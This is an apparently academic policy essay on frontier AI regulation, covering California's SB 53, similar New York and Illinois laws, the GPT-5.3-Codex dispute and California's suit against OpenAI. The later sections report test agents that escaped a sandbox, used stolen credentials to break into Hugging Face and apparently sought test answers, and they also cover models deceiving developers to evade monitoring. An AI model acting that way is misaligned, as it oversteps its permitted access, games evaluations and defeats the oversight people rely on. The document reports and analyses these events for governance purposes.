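Defenders of voluntary frameworks can argue that they are faster than legislation. Anthropic's first framework came out more than two years before SB 53 took effect, and a developer can replace an outdated test without waiting for a legislative session. Alyssa Wong's *Regulatory gaps and democratic oversight*, a commentary from before the EU adopted its AI Act, gives the example of Meta's Oversight Board, which reviews decisions about what people may post on Facebook and Instagram. Meta set up the board quickly, and it can decide cases quickly without being tied to one country's laws.

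Wong also offers much of the counterargument. Legislatures are slow partly because they have to hear from many sides and answer to their constituents. A company that can quickly tighten its rules can also quickly loosen them.

Developers also know more about their models than anyone else. There is little agreement yet on how to test for dangerous capabilities, so it helps to have several companies trying different methods. Wang and colleagues note that voluntary measures allow this experimentation and let companies pursue goals other than minimising legal risk. Legal duties could also make researchers less candid, which a voluntary system may avoid.

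The developers' work is harder to dismiss than either of these arguments. Despite the failing grades, Rost credits them with creating testing protocols, capability thresholds and red-teaming programmes (in which people deliberately try to make a model misbehave) that went beyond what the law required. Without this work, California's legislators would have had to design a system from scratch or wait longer to act.

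All of this is an argument from output legitimacy, which holds that the frameworks deserve support because they work. But the public must be able to see that they work, and the studies of the White House commitments and the frameworks suggest that it often can't. Wong also worries that governments short of technical expertise may write into law choices that companies made for their own purposes, a problem that resembles Teubner's over-socialisation.

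Developers' expertise is also a better reason to let them design tests than to let them be the only judges of the results. Medical device manufacturers presumably know their products better than the Food and Drug Administration does, but the agency still reviews their evidence before they can sell a device, and it can order a recall afterwards.

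## Laws that bind developers to rules they write themselves

Since 1 January 2026, California's SB 53 has made it illegal for a large developer to break its own framework. The developer still writes that framework and judges its own test results. SB 53 doesn't give any California official the power to keep a product off the market, which the Food and Drug Administration has.

### What SB 53 requires

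The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) requires a large developer to "write, implement, comply with, and clearly and conspicuously publish" a framework. The words "comply with" turn the company's own promises into legal duties. They were not in the July 2025 draft, as summarised in the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53* (2025). The bill therefore became stricter on this point, though legislators later weakened it on many others.

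The developer must review its framework at least once a year. If it makes a material change, it must publish the new version and a justification within 30 days of the change. The public gains something from this, because under a voluntary framework the developer did not have to give a reason. But a developer could apparently relax a safeguard, release a model under the relaxed rule and publish its justification three weeks later. The statute also does not make any official responsible for deciding whether the justification is adequate.

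The developer must publish a transparency report before or when it releases a new or substantially modified model. Much of the report is basic product information, such as the languages the model supports and its intended uses. A large developer must also summarize its catastrophic risk assessments, their results, the extent of outside evaluators' involvement, and the other steps it took to follow its framework. It can put all of this in a system card, the technical document that developers often already publish with a new model.

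Some risks arise before any release, when a company's own staff use a model. Large developers must send the state's Office of Emergency Services summaries of their assessments of these risks every three months, or on another reasonable schedule they choose. The July draft would have made developers publish the assessments on their websites. The final statute keeps the summaries confidential and exempts them from California's public records law.

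SB 53 also bans materially false or misleading statements, including a large developer's statements about following its framework. A statement is exempt if the company made it in good faith and it was reasonable in the circumstances. This exemption covers only statements, so a developer that breaks its framework through an honest misreading still breaks the law, although a court could treat the violation as less severe when it sets the fine.

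The maximum fine is $1 million per violation, and only the attorney general can sue for it. The penalty clause covers only large developers. A smaller frontier developer, one that passes the computing threshold but not the revenue threshold, must also publish transparency reports, report incidents and avoid false statements, but the same chapter of the law sets no penalty for failing to do so. The chapter also doesn't authorise courts to halt a release. SB 1047, which Newsom vetoed, would have let the attorney general seek an injunction.

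SB 53 provides for injunctions to protect whistleblowers. An employee whose job is to assess or manage the risk of critical incidents may report a serious danger, or a violation of the statute, to the attorney general, a federal authority or someone inside the company with power to investigate. If the company punishes her, she can sue. Once she shows that her report contributed to the punishment, the company must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have punished her anyway. These protections are strong but cover only a small group. Legislators dropped contractors from it, and the new protections do not cover reports to journalists.

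### Which incidents a developer must report

A developer must report a *critical safety incident* to the Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering it. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, the developer has 24 hours to tell an appropriate authority, such as the police. The statute recognises four kinds of incident:

- someone steals, alters or gains unauthorised access to a model's weights, and this results in death or injury;
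- a catastrophic risk materialises and causes harm;
- the developer loses control of a model, and this causes death or injury;
- a model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to provoke such behaviour and in a way that demonstrates materially increased catastrophic risk.

The July draft was much broader. The table applies both versions to some invented cases.

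| Event | July 2025 draft | Enacted law |
|---|---|---|
| Hackers copy a model's weights, and nobody is hurt | Report | No report |
| A model escapes its developer's control and destroys $5 million of another company's data | Report | No report |
| A model hides its actions from its developer's monitoring during ordinary work, with no sign of increased catastrophic risk | Report | No report |
| Hackers copy a model's weights and use the model to injure one person | Report | Report |

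The first case, the theft of model weights, is the most worrying. If officials heard about a theft at once, they could try to trace the thieves or warn likely targets. Under the enacted law, developers must report it only once somebody has been hurt. The narrow definition spares a small state office from sorting through trivial reports and limits how many people learn about a company's security holes. But a theft of frontier weights is not trivial, and the legislature could have kept that category while narrowing the others.

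The statute defines a critical safety incident inconsistently. Under the separate definition in its whistleblower chapter, a theft of model weights counts if it leads to property damage. So an employee's job can involve incidents that her employer has no duty to report.

The public will learn little from the reports that developers do file. From 2027 the Office of Emergency Services must send the legislature and the governor an anonymised, aggregated summary each year. The office or the attorney general may pass an individual report to the legislature, but must first strongly consider trade secrets and security. An official therefore decides whether elected representatives find out which company had an incident.

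### What the company still decides

*SB 53* (2025), the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's analysis for a hearing on 11 September, describes the bill as "very light-touch" because it does not prescribe any particular standards for what developers disclose.

Two developers could set different thresholds for biological weapons and both comply with SB 53. One might apply extra safeguards once its model can give novices meaningful help with a known pathogen. The other might wait until its model can guide a novice through the whole process without any other source, so its safeguards would start later, perhaps by several models.

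The company also chooses how much risk is acceptable. The legislature defined a catastrophic risk by the size of the harm and set no limit on its probability. A company that estimates a one-in-ten chance of such a disaster may still release its model if its own framework allows it. In the opening findings, legislators wrote that collective safety will depend partly on developers "taking due care", but they did not require due care in any of the sections that follow.

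SB 53 requires a developer to describe its approach to using outside assessors and, for each release, to state how far outsiders were involved. Read literally, a developer could comply by stating that no outsiders were involved. The enacted text does not require independent audits, although some press reports have said that it does from 2030.

The law probably requires some minimum level of detail. The attorney general can seek a fine from a large developer that fails to publish "a compliant document", and could argue that a few paragraphs of good intentions do not describe how a company defines its thresholds. A court would then have to decide how much detail is enough. This could make frameworks clearer, but a developer could still satisfy the court with a very high threshold if it described that threshold clearly.

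### Enforced self-regulation, without the approval

The idea of punishing companies for breaking their own rules is much older than frontier AI. The criminologist John Braithwaite set it out in *Enforced Self-Regulation* (1982). He thought that government rules fit individual companies badly and take too long to update, while companies left alone write rules that suit themselves. His solution had several steps:

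1. The government orders each company to write rules for its own circumstances.
2. A public agency approves the rules or sends them back as too weak, after interested groups have had a chance to comment.
3. An independent compliance group inside the company checks whether staff follow the rules.
4. If managers overrule the compliance group, its head must tell the agency.
5. The state punishes violations of the approved rules.

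Under SB 53, as in Braithwaite's model, a company writes its own rules and the state can penalize it for breaking them. However, SB 53 doesn't require a public body to approve the rules, and employees may report violations to the state but don't have to. The lack of approval greatly weakens the democratic case for the law, because no public body takes responsibility for a company's rules, as one does in Braithwaite's model. The rules gain legal force even if no official has read them.

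Frontier AI has only a handful of large developers, so one standard objection to Braithwaite's scheme, that an agency would be overwhelmed by thousands of separate rulebooks, has little force here. A better reason not to require agency approval is that few officials could yet say whether a threshold is too high. An agency without that expertise might approve whatever it received, and its approval would make a weak framework look safer than it was.

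In *Management-Based Regulation* (2003), the legal scholar Cary Coglianese and the political scientist David Lazer distinguish three stages at which a government can intervene in a company's work. It can require a particular technology, such as a filter on a chimney, or a result, such as a maximum level of pollution. It can also require the company to study its own hazards and plan how to control them. Food safety law often takes this third approach by requiring processors to identify the points where contamination could enter their production lines and to monitor those points.

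Coglianese and Lazer thought planning requirements made most sense when companies differ a lot and the government cannot easily measure the result it wants. The second condition fits frontier AI well. A regulator can sample river water to measure pollution, but it can't measure a company's success at preventing a disaster that has never happened. This also makes a bad plan hard to detect, whereas a food inspector can at least test the food.

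*From Principles to Rules* (2024), by Jonas Schuett, Markus Anderljung and colleagues, argues for starting with loose regulation of frontier AI. It compares broad principles, such as "frontier models should be safe and secure", with specific rules, such as a named test that every model must pass. Specific rules are easier to enforce but go out of date and encourage box-ticking. The paper recommends that governments begin with principles, supervise closely how developers apply them, build up expertise quickly and then move towards rules.

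SB 53 adopts only part of this advice. It has no binding principle that a model should be acceptably safe, so a court has no standard to apply when a framework is weak. It also provides for little supervision, and the officials who would need to learn how to write good rules will mostly be reading summaries.

### Who chose this design

In 2024, legislators considered a stronger bill, SB 1047, which would have prohibited the release of a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm. A developer would have had to hire an outside auditor and, before training, prepare safety protocols that included a way to shut the model down completely. A new state board would have issued guidance and auditing standards. "Unreasonable risk" is vague, but it is a public standard, and judges have long experience deciding what is reasonable.

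In his message vetoing SB 1047, Newsom wrote that a law covering only the largest and most expensive models could give the public "a false sense of security". He also wanted regulation to rest on evidence about what AI systems can do. SB 53 uses the same computing threshold, so his first objection would seem to apply to it too, yet he signed it. The main difference between the bills was how much they demanded.

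The expert group that Newsom had convened came between the two bills. Its leaders were Fei-Fei Li of Stanford, Jennifer Tour Chayes of Berkeley and Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, then president of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, a think tank. The group's final report, *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025), recommended a "trust but verify" approach, in which companies would manage their own risks and disclose how they did so, and others would check the disclosures.

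Elected legislators removed much of the verification that this group of unelected experts had recommended. In July 2025, the Assembly committee added yearly audits, starting in 2030, to the bill to carry out the group's recommendation on outside assessment. In September, legislators removed the audits, cut the maximum fine from $10 million to $1 million, raised the revenue threshold from $100 million to $500 million, and narrowed the definition of an incident.

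Legislators decided in a hurry who would check the companies. The amended text was dated 5 September. The California Legislature's floor analysis, *SB 53* (2025), records that the Assembly passed it a week later by 45 votes to 7, and LegiScan's *CA SB53* (2025) records that the Senate agreed the next day by 29 votes to 8. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection noted that some advocates might not have had time to update their positions. By Schmidt's standard of throughput legitimacy, this was a poor process.

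The September amendments also replaced the attorney general's power to adjust which developers the law covers with yearly recommendations from the Department of Technology. This change was modest. The attorney general could not have used the power to cover less wealthy companies or companies well behind the frontier, and neither the July draft nor the final law let anyone raise a company's safety standards by regulation. Californians also elect their attorney general, so the change moved a limited power from one elected office to another.

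### What New York and Illinois do differently

New York's framework duty is slightly more demanding than California's. The New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026) requires a developer to describe "in detail" how it "handles" each topic, while California requires a description of how it "approaches" them. New York's wording should make vague frameworks easier to challenge. A developer also needs the agreement of the state's new office to report on internal risks less often than every three months. Illinois likewise provides for its emergency agency to agree to the schedule.

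The new office in New York is more independent of the legislature's yearly timetable than any California agency. Fees on developers will fund it, according to the compliance publication Global Relay. Its authority to adopt regulations is the clearest transfer of power to an appointed body in the three framework laws. The office must report every year to the governor and named legislative leaders of both parties, and include any amendments to the act that it recommends.

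Both states have created something close to a registration system. Public.Law's *N.Y. General Business Law Section 1428* bars a large developer from developing, deploying or operating a frontier model unless it has a current disclosure statement on file and has paid its share of the costs. Developers must renew the statement every two years. The Illinois General Assembly's engrossed text of SB 315 (the version that incorporates amendments made before final passage) requires yearly renewal and a list of the company's main owners, with a penalty of $1,000 a day for failing to file. Neither system requires a developer to prove that its model is safe before registering.

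New York and Illinois set higher penalties for repeat violations, up to $3 million each, while California caps the penalty for any violation at $1 million. Illinois expressly rules out lawsuits by members of the public. New York's act has no section on whistleblowers.

The 72-hour deadline for reporting incidents is much shorter than California's 15 days, but both states copied California's definition of a critical safety incident, so developers must report the same narrow set of events. New York replaced a broader definition with California's. Global Relay described the act as covering theft of a model, unauthorised access and critical failures of technical controls, none of which necessarily involves an injury.

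### The GPT-5.3-Codex dispute

About five weeks after SB 53 took effect, an outside group accused OpenAI of breaking it. *OpenAI disputes watchdog's claim it violated California's new AI safety law* (Nolan, 2026) covered the dispute in Fortune. In early February 2026, OpenAI had released GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said it was the first model to reach the "High" level for cybersecurity under the company's Preparedness Framework. At that level, OpenAI treats a model as capable enough to contribute to serious cyberattacks.

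The framework requires special safeguards for models with high cyber risk, in case the model itself misbehaves, for example by deceiving people, sabotaging safety research or hiding what it can do. The Midas Project, a watchdog group, said OpenAI did not appear to have put these safeguards in place before the release. The group interpreted the framework as requiring them for any model that reached the High level.

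OpenAI replied that the safeguards were necessary only when high cyber capability occurs "in conjunction with" long-range autonomy, the ability to work independently over long periods. It conceded that the framework's wording was "ambiguous" and said it had clarified its meaning by making this point in the safety report published with the model. OpenAI said its tests and internal experts had found no long-range autonomy in GPT-5.3-Codex, but acknowledged that it had no definitive way to measure this ability and was relying on substitute tests.

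Nathan Calvin of Encode, a group that had sponsored SB 53, did not find the documents ambiguous. The Midas Project added that an earlier, weaker OpenAI model already had the world's highest scores on benchmarks of autonomous work. It also argued that OpenAI should have fixed any unclear wording before releasing the newer model.

If the attorney general sued, a court would first have to decide what the framework means. Courts often read an ambiguous sentence in a contract against whoever wrote it, which would favour the Midas Project. But a framework isn't a contract, and people facing a penalty are usually entitled to fair warning of what the rule forbids, which would favour OpenAI. That argument is weaker than usual here because OpenAI wrote the rule. SB 53 also directs courts to interpret the act liberally to achieve its purposes, though that instruction may not extend to a company's document.

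How courts interpret unclear commitments would matter far beyond one model, because it would affect how developers write them. If courts resolve doubts in the developer's favour, its lawyers have a strong reason to keep its commitments vague. Resolving doubts against the developer would encourage it to write clearly, and perhaps also to promise less.

The court might also have to decide whether the safety report clarified the framework or changed it. If the report added a condition, OpenAI had made a material modification and owed the public a new version of the framework with a justification. The court would also need to determine which version applied on the day of the release.

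Even if the court accepted OpenAI's reading, it would still need to decide whether GPT-5.3-Codex lacked long-range autonomy. Judges could hear experts, but they might prefer to ask only whether OpenAI had followed its own procedure for answering that question. The court would then be adopting the company's judgement as the legal standard, which is the over-socialisation Teubner warned about. A separate claim that OpenAI had made false statements would be harder to win, since OpenAI could say that it had described its compliance reasonably and in good faith.

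Either side could win on the facts Fortune reported. OpenAI's admission that its wording was ambiguous weakens the claim that it plainly broke a promise, but it also shows how poorly the framework worked as a rule. The law did not help anyone settle the matter. The attorney general's office told Nolan it was committed to enforcing the state's AI laws but would neither confirm nor deny an investigation. The Midas Project could not sue OpenAI itself, so it had to rely on publicity and argument, as it would under a voluntary framework. The possibility of a lawsuit did give OpenAI more reason to answer.

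### What a fine would cost

The maximum fine of $1 million equals about 17 and a half hours of revenue for a company that only just counts as a large developer, with yearly revenue of $500 million. A company with yearly revenue of $20 billion takes in that much in about 26 minutes, and delaying an important model by a day could easily cost it more than the fine. The earlier maximum of $10 million would have equaled less than four and a half hours of that company's revenue.

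The total could be higher, because the limit applies to each violation and SB 53 does not define what counts as one. A developer that omitted four safeguards from two models might have committed one violation or eight. SB 1047 would have tied penalties to the cost of the computing used to train the model. A developer whose model caused certain kinds of harm, or an imminent risk to public safety, could have owed up to 10% of that cost, and up to 30% for a repeat offence. For a model with $100 million in computing costs, those limits would have been $10 million and $30 million.

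The fine alone is therefore unlikely to deter a leading developer. A public judgment that a company had broken its safety promises might be a stronger deterrent, since customers, investors and other governments would notice. But the attorney general would first have to bring a case and win it.

### "Trust but verify" after a year

*Trust but Verify* (Singer, Ziosi and colleagues, 2026), the Carnegie Endowment's guide to putting SB 53 into practice, defends the law as a way of collecting evidence. Legislators may entrench rules that don't work if they act too early, or leave the public exposed if they wait. Making companies disclose what they know should help the next legislature choose.

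This is a good argument for disclosure, and it gives the light duties of SB 53 a purpose beyond the conduct of any single company. But it depends on the quality of the evidence. The companies design the tests, summarise the results and may redact their published documents to protect trade secrets or security. They must keep the unredacted versions for five years, but SB 53, unlike SB 1047, has no clause letting the attorney general ask for them. He could presumably obtain some documents in a lawsuit, but he would have to decide whether to sue based on what he could already see.

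Singer, Ziosi and colleagues write that the approach empowers public bodies to check what companies claim. This seems generous to SB 53 as enacted, which provides for reports and fines but not for inspections or mandatory outside tests. Singer and colleagues accept that California needs a stronger system for evaluating models and must make sure it receives enough information about serious incidents. They note, as an example of how risks have grown, that models have gained unauthorised access to external databases. A developer would often have no duty under SB 53 to report such an event if nobody was hurt.

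They also list basic questions that remain open, including which companies the law should cover, how detailed frameworks should be and how officials should sort incident reports. Only the legislature can decide which companies the law covers. The other two answers will depend heavily on what officials ask for and what companies volunteer, in discussions that voters may never hear about. The guide's summary mentions no penalty under SB 53 during the law's first year.

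Few people have the expertise for these discussions, and they move between the institutions involved. Cuéllar, who helped lead the governor's expert group and contributed to the Carnegie guide, has since joined Anthropic. Another contributor, Michael Chen, now works at the Office of Emergency Services, and Dean Ball, who advised on the guide, now works at OpenAI. The guide discloses all of these moves. They do not show that anyone's advice was biased, but they make it harder for the state to find expert advisers with no past or future connection to a developer.

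### The five questions

| Question | California | What New York or Illinois changes |
|---|---|---|
| Who writes the rule? | The developer writes the framework; the legislature chose the topics | New York's office can add reporting rules |
| Who can demand an explanation? | Developers must publish reasons for changes and summaries for releases; no official has a specific power to ask further questions | The state agency must agree before a developer reports on internal risks less often |
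| Who judges? | The developer, then a court if the attorney general sues | Illinois adds private auditors |
| Who can punish? | A court, in a case that only the attorney general can bring, with fines of up to $1 million per violation | Fines of up to $3 million for repeat violations |
| Who can change the rule? | The developer can change its framework if it publishes its reasons within 30 days; only the legislature can change the statutory duties | New York's office can adopt regulations |

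The biggest change from a voluntary framework is on the fourth question, because an elected official can now ask a court to punish a developer for breaking its own commitments. Almost nothing has changed on the first question. California has not given any agency or committee the power to set safety thresholds, so the complaint that legislation hands this power to unelected officials does not apply to SB 53. Companies still set the thresholds, as they did before. City councils lost some power, because SB 53 overrides any local law adopted since the start of 2025 that specifically regulates how frontier developers manage catastrophic risk.

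## Promises made binding by general law

California's attorney general can sue an AI developer without relying on SB 53. On 16 November 2026, Attorney General Rob Bonta sued OpenAI under two laws that apply to every business in the state. One is the Unfair Competition Law, which prohibits unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business practices. The other lets officials act against a *public nuisance*, which is conduct that interferes with rights the whole community shares. The case is the first by a state over cyberattacks that OpenAI's models carried out on their own, according to Reuters' *California takes OpenAI to court over rogue AI behaviour*.

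General laws can give legal force to a safety promise that no AI statute requires. A company that breaks its promise may have deceived the people who heard it. The promise may also help an injured person prove that the company was careless, or help the state prove that the company knew it was endangering the public.

### The attack on Hugging Face

Hugging Face is an online platform for sharing AI models and datasets. In July 2026, OpenAI was testing the hacking abilities of experimental models in a *sandbox*, a computing environment that should have had no internet access. The models were running as agents, which carry out tasks with little human direction. Some escaped and used stolen credentials and a previously unknown vulnerability to break into Hugging Face, the Associated Press reported in *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026). Bonta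 alleges that about 700 agents took part over roughly two and a half days, according to Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026). Hugging Face said the agents accessed five customer datasets and seemed to be looking for the answers to the test.

OpenAI has acknowledged that its models bypassed the controls, but it and the state disagree about fault. In the *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief*, California Attorney General Bonta calls the attack "entirely foreseeable". He alleges that during testing OpenAI deliberately left out safeguards that it builds into its public models, and that in the weeks before the attack it ignored or missed signs that agents had escaped. OpenAI says it learned that it had lost control only when Hugging Face told it about the attack days later.

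Bonta also says OpenAI admitted to his office that it had lost control of agents more than 80 times during testing, while it had publicly disclosed only 27 such incidents. IBTimes UK points out in *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures* (2026) that these were self-reported incidents, not confirmed cyberattacks.

OpenAI's spokesperson, Drew Pusateri, replied that the lawsuit "appears to single out OpenAI" over a challenge that every major AI lab has identified. He said the company had published technical and independent reports, strengthened its safeguards and engaged constructively with the attorney general. Bonta's claims about OpenAI's fault are still allegations. No court had ruled on them when IBTimes UK covered the filing, and there has been little news since. *California AG Bonta filed lawsuit against OpenAI over model security, public safety*, a Reuters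 item, reports that he repeated the accusations in his weekly newsletter.

### Deception

The Federal Trade Commission Act prohibits unfair or deceptive practices in commerce. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces the act, treats a statement as deceptive if it is likely to mislead consumers acting reasonably and is *material*, meaning likely to affect their choices. A statement can be deceptive even if the company had no duty to make it.

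American privacy policies became enforceable this way. Few websites had a legal duty to publish one, but the FTC could act against a company whose practices did not match its policy. Facebook settled such a case by accepting a privacy order that took effect in 2012, and in 2019 it agreed to pay $5 billion for breaking that order. The FTC needed both steps because it generally cannot fine a company for a first deceptive statement.

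California's attorney general can seek penalties straight away under the Unfair Competition Law. "Fraudulent" also has an unusually wide meaning under that law, because the state has to show that members of the public were likely to be deceived, but not that the company meant to deceive them. SB 53, by contrast, exempts reasonable statements made in good faith.

In his deception claim, Bonta compares what OpenAI told the public with what it did. He alleges that OpenAI assured people that it monitored its models robustly and tested them in sandboxes strong enough to contain them. Instead, he says, the company "failed to comply with its own internal policies" and continued experiments despite evidence that its safeguards were insufficient. Breaking an internal policy does not deceive customers who have never seen it, but if OpenAI's public statements implied that it tested carefully, a record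 of staff ignoring the company's own rules would be good evidence that the statements were misleading.

OpenAI could answer that its sandboxes made no difference to its customers. Someone who pays for ChatGPT to help with letters may never have thought about how OpenAI tests unreleased models, though a bank deciding whether to give OpenAI's agents access to its systems might care a great deal. Deception law is generally a weak way to enforce safety promises because it protects the people who heard them. Hugging Face would have suffered the same attack if OpenAI had promised nothing, and other people endangered by a frontier model may never have heard of its developer.

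The Unfair Competition Law partly makes up for this because it also covers unfair and unlawful practices. The state claims that OpenAI allowed its agents to enter other organisations' systems without authorisation, which would be a wrong regardless of what the company had told its customers.

### Where SB 53 fits in

Under the Unfair Competition Law, an "unlawful" practice can be a violation of almost any other law, so Bonta could use it to pursue a breach of SB 53. The title page of his complaint lists only the Unfair Competition Law and the nuisance statute, which does not settle whether he also alleges that OpenAI violated SB 53. The Associated Press's account of the case, NPR's *California sues OpenAI over hacking risks* (2026) and the Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* do not mention SB 53.

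He had good reasons to lead with the general laws. Most categories of reportable incident under SB 53 require death or injury, so the law fits the Hugging Face attack badly. He could have tried to show that OpenAI broke its published framework, but that would probably have led to an argument about wording like the one over GPT-5.3-Codex.

The general laws also offer stronger remedies than SB 53's fine. According to Engadget's *California sues OpenAI after that Hugging Face rogue hacking incident* (2026), Bonta wants an *injunction*, a court order to stop the alleged practices and remove the danger. It would require OpenAI to set up monitoring systems and secure test environments. He also wants OpenAI to return any money it obtained improperly, give up any profits from the alleged violations and pay civil penalties.

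He seeks penalties of $2,500 for each violation by each of the two named defendants, the nonprofit OpenAI Foundation and the company it controls, OpenAI Group PBC. The sum OpenAI might owe depends much more on how a judge counts violations than on the $2,500 figure. If a court counted each of 80 incidents as one violation by each defendant, the total would be $400,000, which is less than SB 53's maximum for a single violation. But courts can also count misleading messages as violations. In 2022 a California appeals court upheld about $302 million in penalties against Johnson & Johnson over its marketing of pelvic mesh implants, at $1,250 for each of more than 240,000 violations.

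Before passing SB 53, legislators left out injunctions against developers and cut the maximum fine by 90%. Bonta is now asking for an injunction and possibly much larger penalties under the Unfair Competition Law. Legislators could have exempted frontier developers from that law and did not, so he is using a power they left him, even if this could look like a way around their compromise.

### Negligence

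The usual claim of someone harmed by another's carelessness is *negligence*, which Bonta's title page does not list. The injured person must show that the company owed them a duty of care, took less care than a reasonable company would have, and so caused the harm. A published safety standard can help show what a reasonable company would have done.

Suppose a developer's AI agents escape from a test and shut down a hospital's computers. The hospital's lawyers could show the court the developer's framework, in which it promised to monitor its agents constantly. They could also present the frameworks of rival developers that made the same promise and kept it. The developer would then struggle to argue that constant monitoring was impractical or that nobody had thought of it.

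This evidence is not conclusive. A company's own rules may demand more than reasonable care does, and if courts treated every internal rule as the legal minimum, companies would have a reason to write weaker ones. Industry practice is not conclusive either. In the *T.J. Hooper* case of 1932, a US appeals court held a tugboat owner liable for barges lost in a storm because its tugs had no working radios to pick up the weather forecast. Most other tugs lacked them too, but the court held that a whole industry can be too slow to adopt a sensible precaution.

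OpenAI's complaint that the state has singled it out resembles the tugboat owner's defence. NPR reports that Anthropic and Meta have also found that their systems hacked into places they should not have. *California sues OpenAI over AI agents' summer hacking spree* (Johnson, 2026) reports that METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, has told Congress that many frontier companies rely mainly on other AI systems to monitor the models they test, or on written instructions to restrain them. In a negligence case, OpenAI could use this testimony to argue that it did what its competitors do, while the other side could use it to argue that they are all careless.

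Florida has already sued OpenAI for negligence, in a different kind of case. Its attorney general filed a complaint on 1 June 2026 over harm to ChatGPT users, with ten counts that did not require a statute about AI. They include negligence, deceptive practices, strict liability (responsibility for harm without proof of carelessness) and public nuisance, according to PPC Land's *Florida sues OpenAI and Sam Altman over ChatGPT public safety risks* (2026). Florida wants up to $10,000 per violation, four times California's figure, and asks the court in its complaint to hold Altman personally liable.

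### Public nuisance

A nuisance claim does not depend on a promise. The state must show that the company's conduct interferes substantially and unreasonably with a right the public shares, such as safe passage along a road. Whether an interference is unreasonable depends partly on what society gains from the conduct. California argues that the harm OpenAI's unsafe testing could do to businesses, public institutions and internet users outweighs the testing's social value.

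Safety documents can show what a company knew. Bonta points out that OpenAI had been warning of AI-powered cyberattacks for nearly a decade. A framework that describes in detail how a model might escape its sandbox is strong evidence that the company foresaw an escape. That makes it harder to call the attack a freak accident, but it also gives cautious lawyers a reason to remove the detail from the next version.

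Courts disagree about how broadly nuisance law applies. California courts ordered three companies to pay into a fund for removing lead paint from older homes because the companies or their predecessors had promoted the paint while knowing it was dangerous. In 2021, Oklahoma's highest court threw out a judgment against Johnson & Johnson over opioid painkillers and warned against using nuisance law to regulate products in general. California's courts are more receptive to such claims, but the lead paint was still on the walls when they ruled. The Hugging Face attack ended within days, and OpenAI says it has since built more isolated test environments and restricted internet access, so Bonta will need to persuade the court that OpenAI's testing is still dangerous.

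### The White House accord

On 29 September 2026, about seven weeks before California sued, leading AI developers signed an accord at the White House. An analysis by the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, sets out its four commitments. Each company must:

1. put in place "robust internal controls" to monitor what its models can do and how they behave;
2. give an internal team the power to make sure that these controls work;
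3. have an external auditor evaluate how well it has carried out the first two commitments;
4. assign an independent committee of its board to oversee the team and review the auditor's reports.

The accord is voluntary and sets no penalty for a company that ignores it. But the companies made their commitments in public, and the Cato analysis repeats an argument that this lets the FTC punish a company that breaks them. The FTC would treat the commitments like a privacy policy. If a signatory falsely told customers that an outside auditor had checked its controls, business customers might well rely on that statement.

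The argument is weaker for the most important commitment, robust controls. The FTC can easily find out whether a company has hired an auditor, but the accord does not define "robust". The Cato analysis asks who would decide whether controls are robust, and whether a good audit would protect a company from legal action. A broken promise is also not necessarily deceptive. A company that sincerely promised robust controls but built poor ones may not have misled anyone until it described those controls as robust.

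An FTC official confirmed to Reuters the day after the signing that the agency was investigating Anthropic, OpenAI and other AI companies. The agency can use an inquiry to compare the companies' public statements with their internal records. The inquiry does not mean that the FTC has found a violation or will use the accord against anyone.

Courts could apply the accord more widely than the FTC could. If most developers follow it, a judge in a negligence case might treat it as the industry's standard of care and apply it to a company that never signed. The Cato analysis welcomes the accord overall but notes that smaller companies took no part in negotiating it. They could be bound by a rule that their biggest competitors negotiated with the White House and that no legislature voted on.

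A promise to an official is firmer when it is part of a binding agreement. California attorney general Rob Bonta obtained such an agreement from OpenAI in 2025, when he cleared the company's restructuring. It included security commitments, among them an internal committee to review the safety of each model, according to *California attorney general Rob Bonta investigates OpenAI over the Hugging Face hack* (2026), a summary of Politico's reporting in the e-commerce newsletter Shopifreaks. OpenAI wanted Bonta's approval, which gave him leverage that officials rarely have over a developer.

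### Who holds the power

The table applies the five questions to California's case and to a possible FTC case over the accord.

| Question | California's suit | An FTC case over the accord |
|---|---|---|
| Who writes the rule? | The legislature wrote the general prohibitions; OpenAI wrote its promises; a judge would decide what safeguards were adequate | Congress prohibited deception; the companies and the White House agreed the commitments |
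| Who can demand an explanation? | The attorney general, by subpoena and then through the court | The FTC, through its own investigative powers |
| Who judges? | A judge, subject to appeal | The commissioners or a federal judge, subject to appeal |
| Who can punish? | The court, with orders, penalties and the surrender of profits | The FTC can order a company to stop; fines usually follow only if it breaks the order |
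| Who can change the rule? | The legislature; higher courts, by reinterpreting the law; OpenAI, for its future promises | Congress, for the law; the companies and the White House, for the commitments |

The main advantage of general law over SB 53 is that an official can demand an explanation. California Attorney General Bonta served OpenAI with an investigative subpoena on 30 September, before he had filed a case, according to his office's announcement, *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena* (2026). He says the company answered his subpoenas with "a smattering of publicly available information", blog posts and redacted copies of a few dozen communications. OpenAI says it has engaged constructively. Even if OpenAI's response was as limited as Bonta says, a judge can now order the company to hand over more.

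Californians elect their attorney general, so voters can remove him if he brings bad cases or ignores good ones. Writing about the suit in his newsletter helps him account to them for his decisions. It also brings him publicity, which gives an elected prosecutor a reason to prefer famous defendants. But he also faces pressure not to sue AI companies. The Los Angeles Times reports that AI investment, half of it linked to Anthropic and OpenAI, helped turn the state's budget deficit into a surplus.

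FTC commissioners are further from voters, since the president appoints them and the Senate confirms them. The administration that arranged the accord therefore has a large say in who would enforce it. The Cato analysis raises the concern that, because the accord doesn't mention sanctions, the executive has wide latitude to punish companies with little justification. The omission would also let the executive overlook a breach by a company it favoured.

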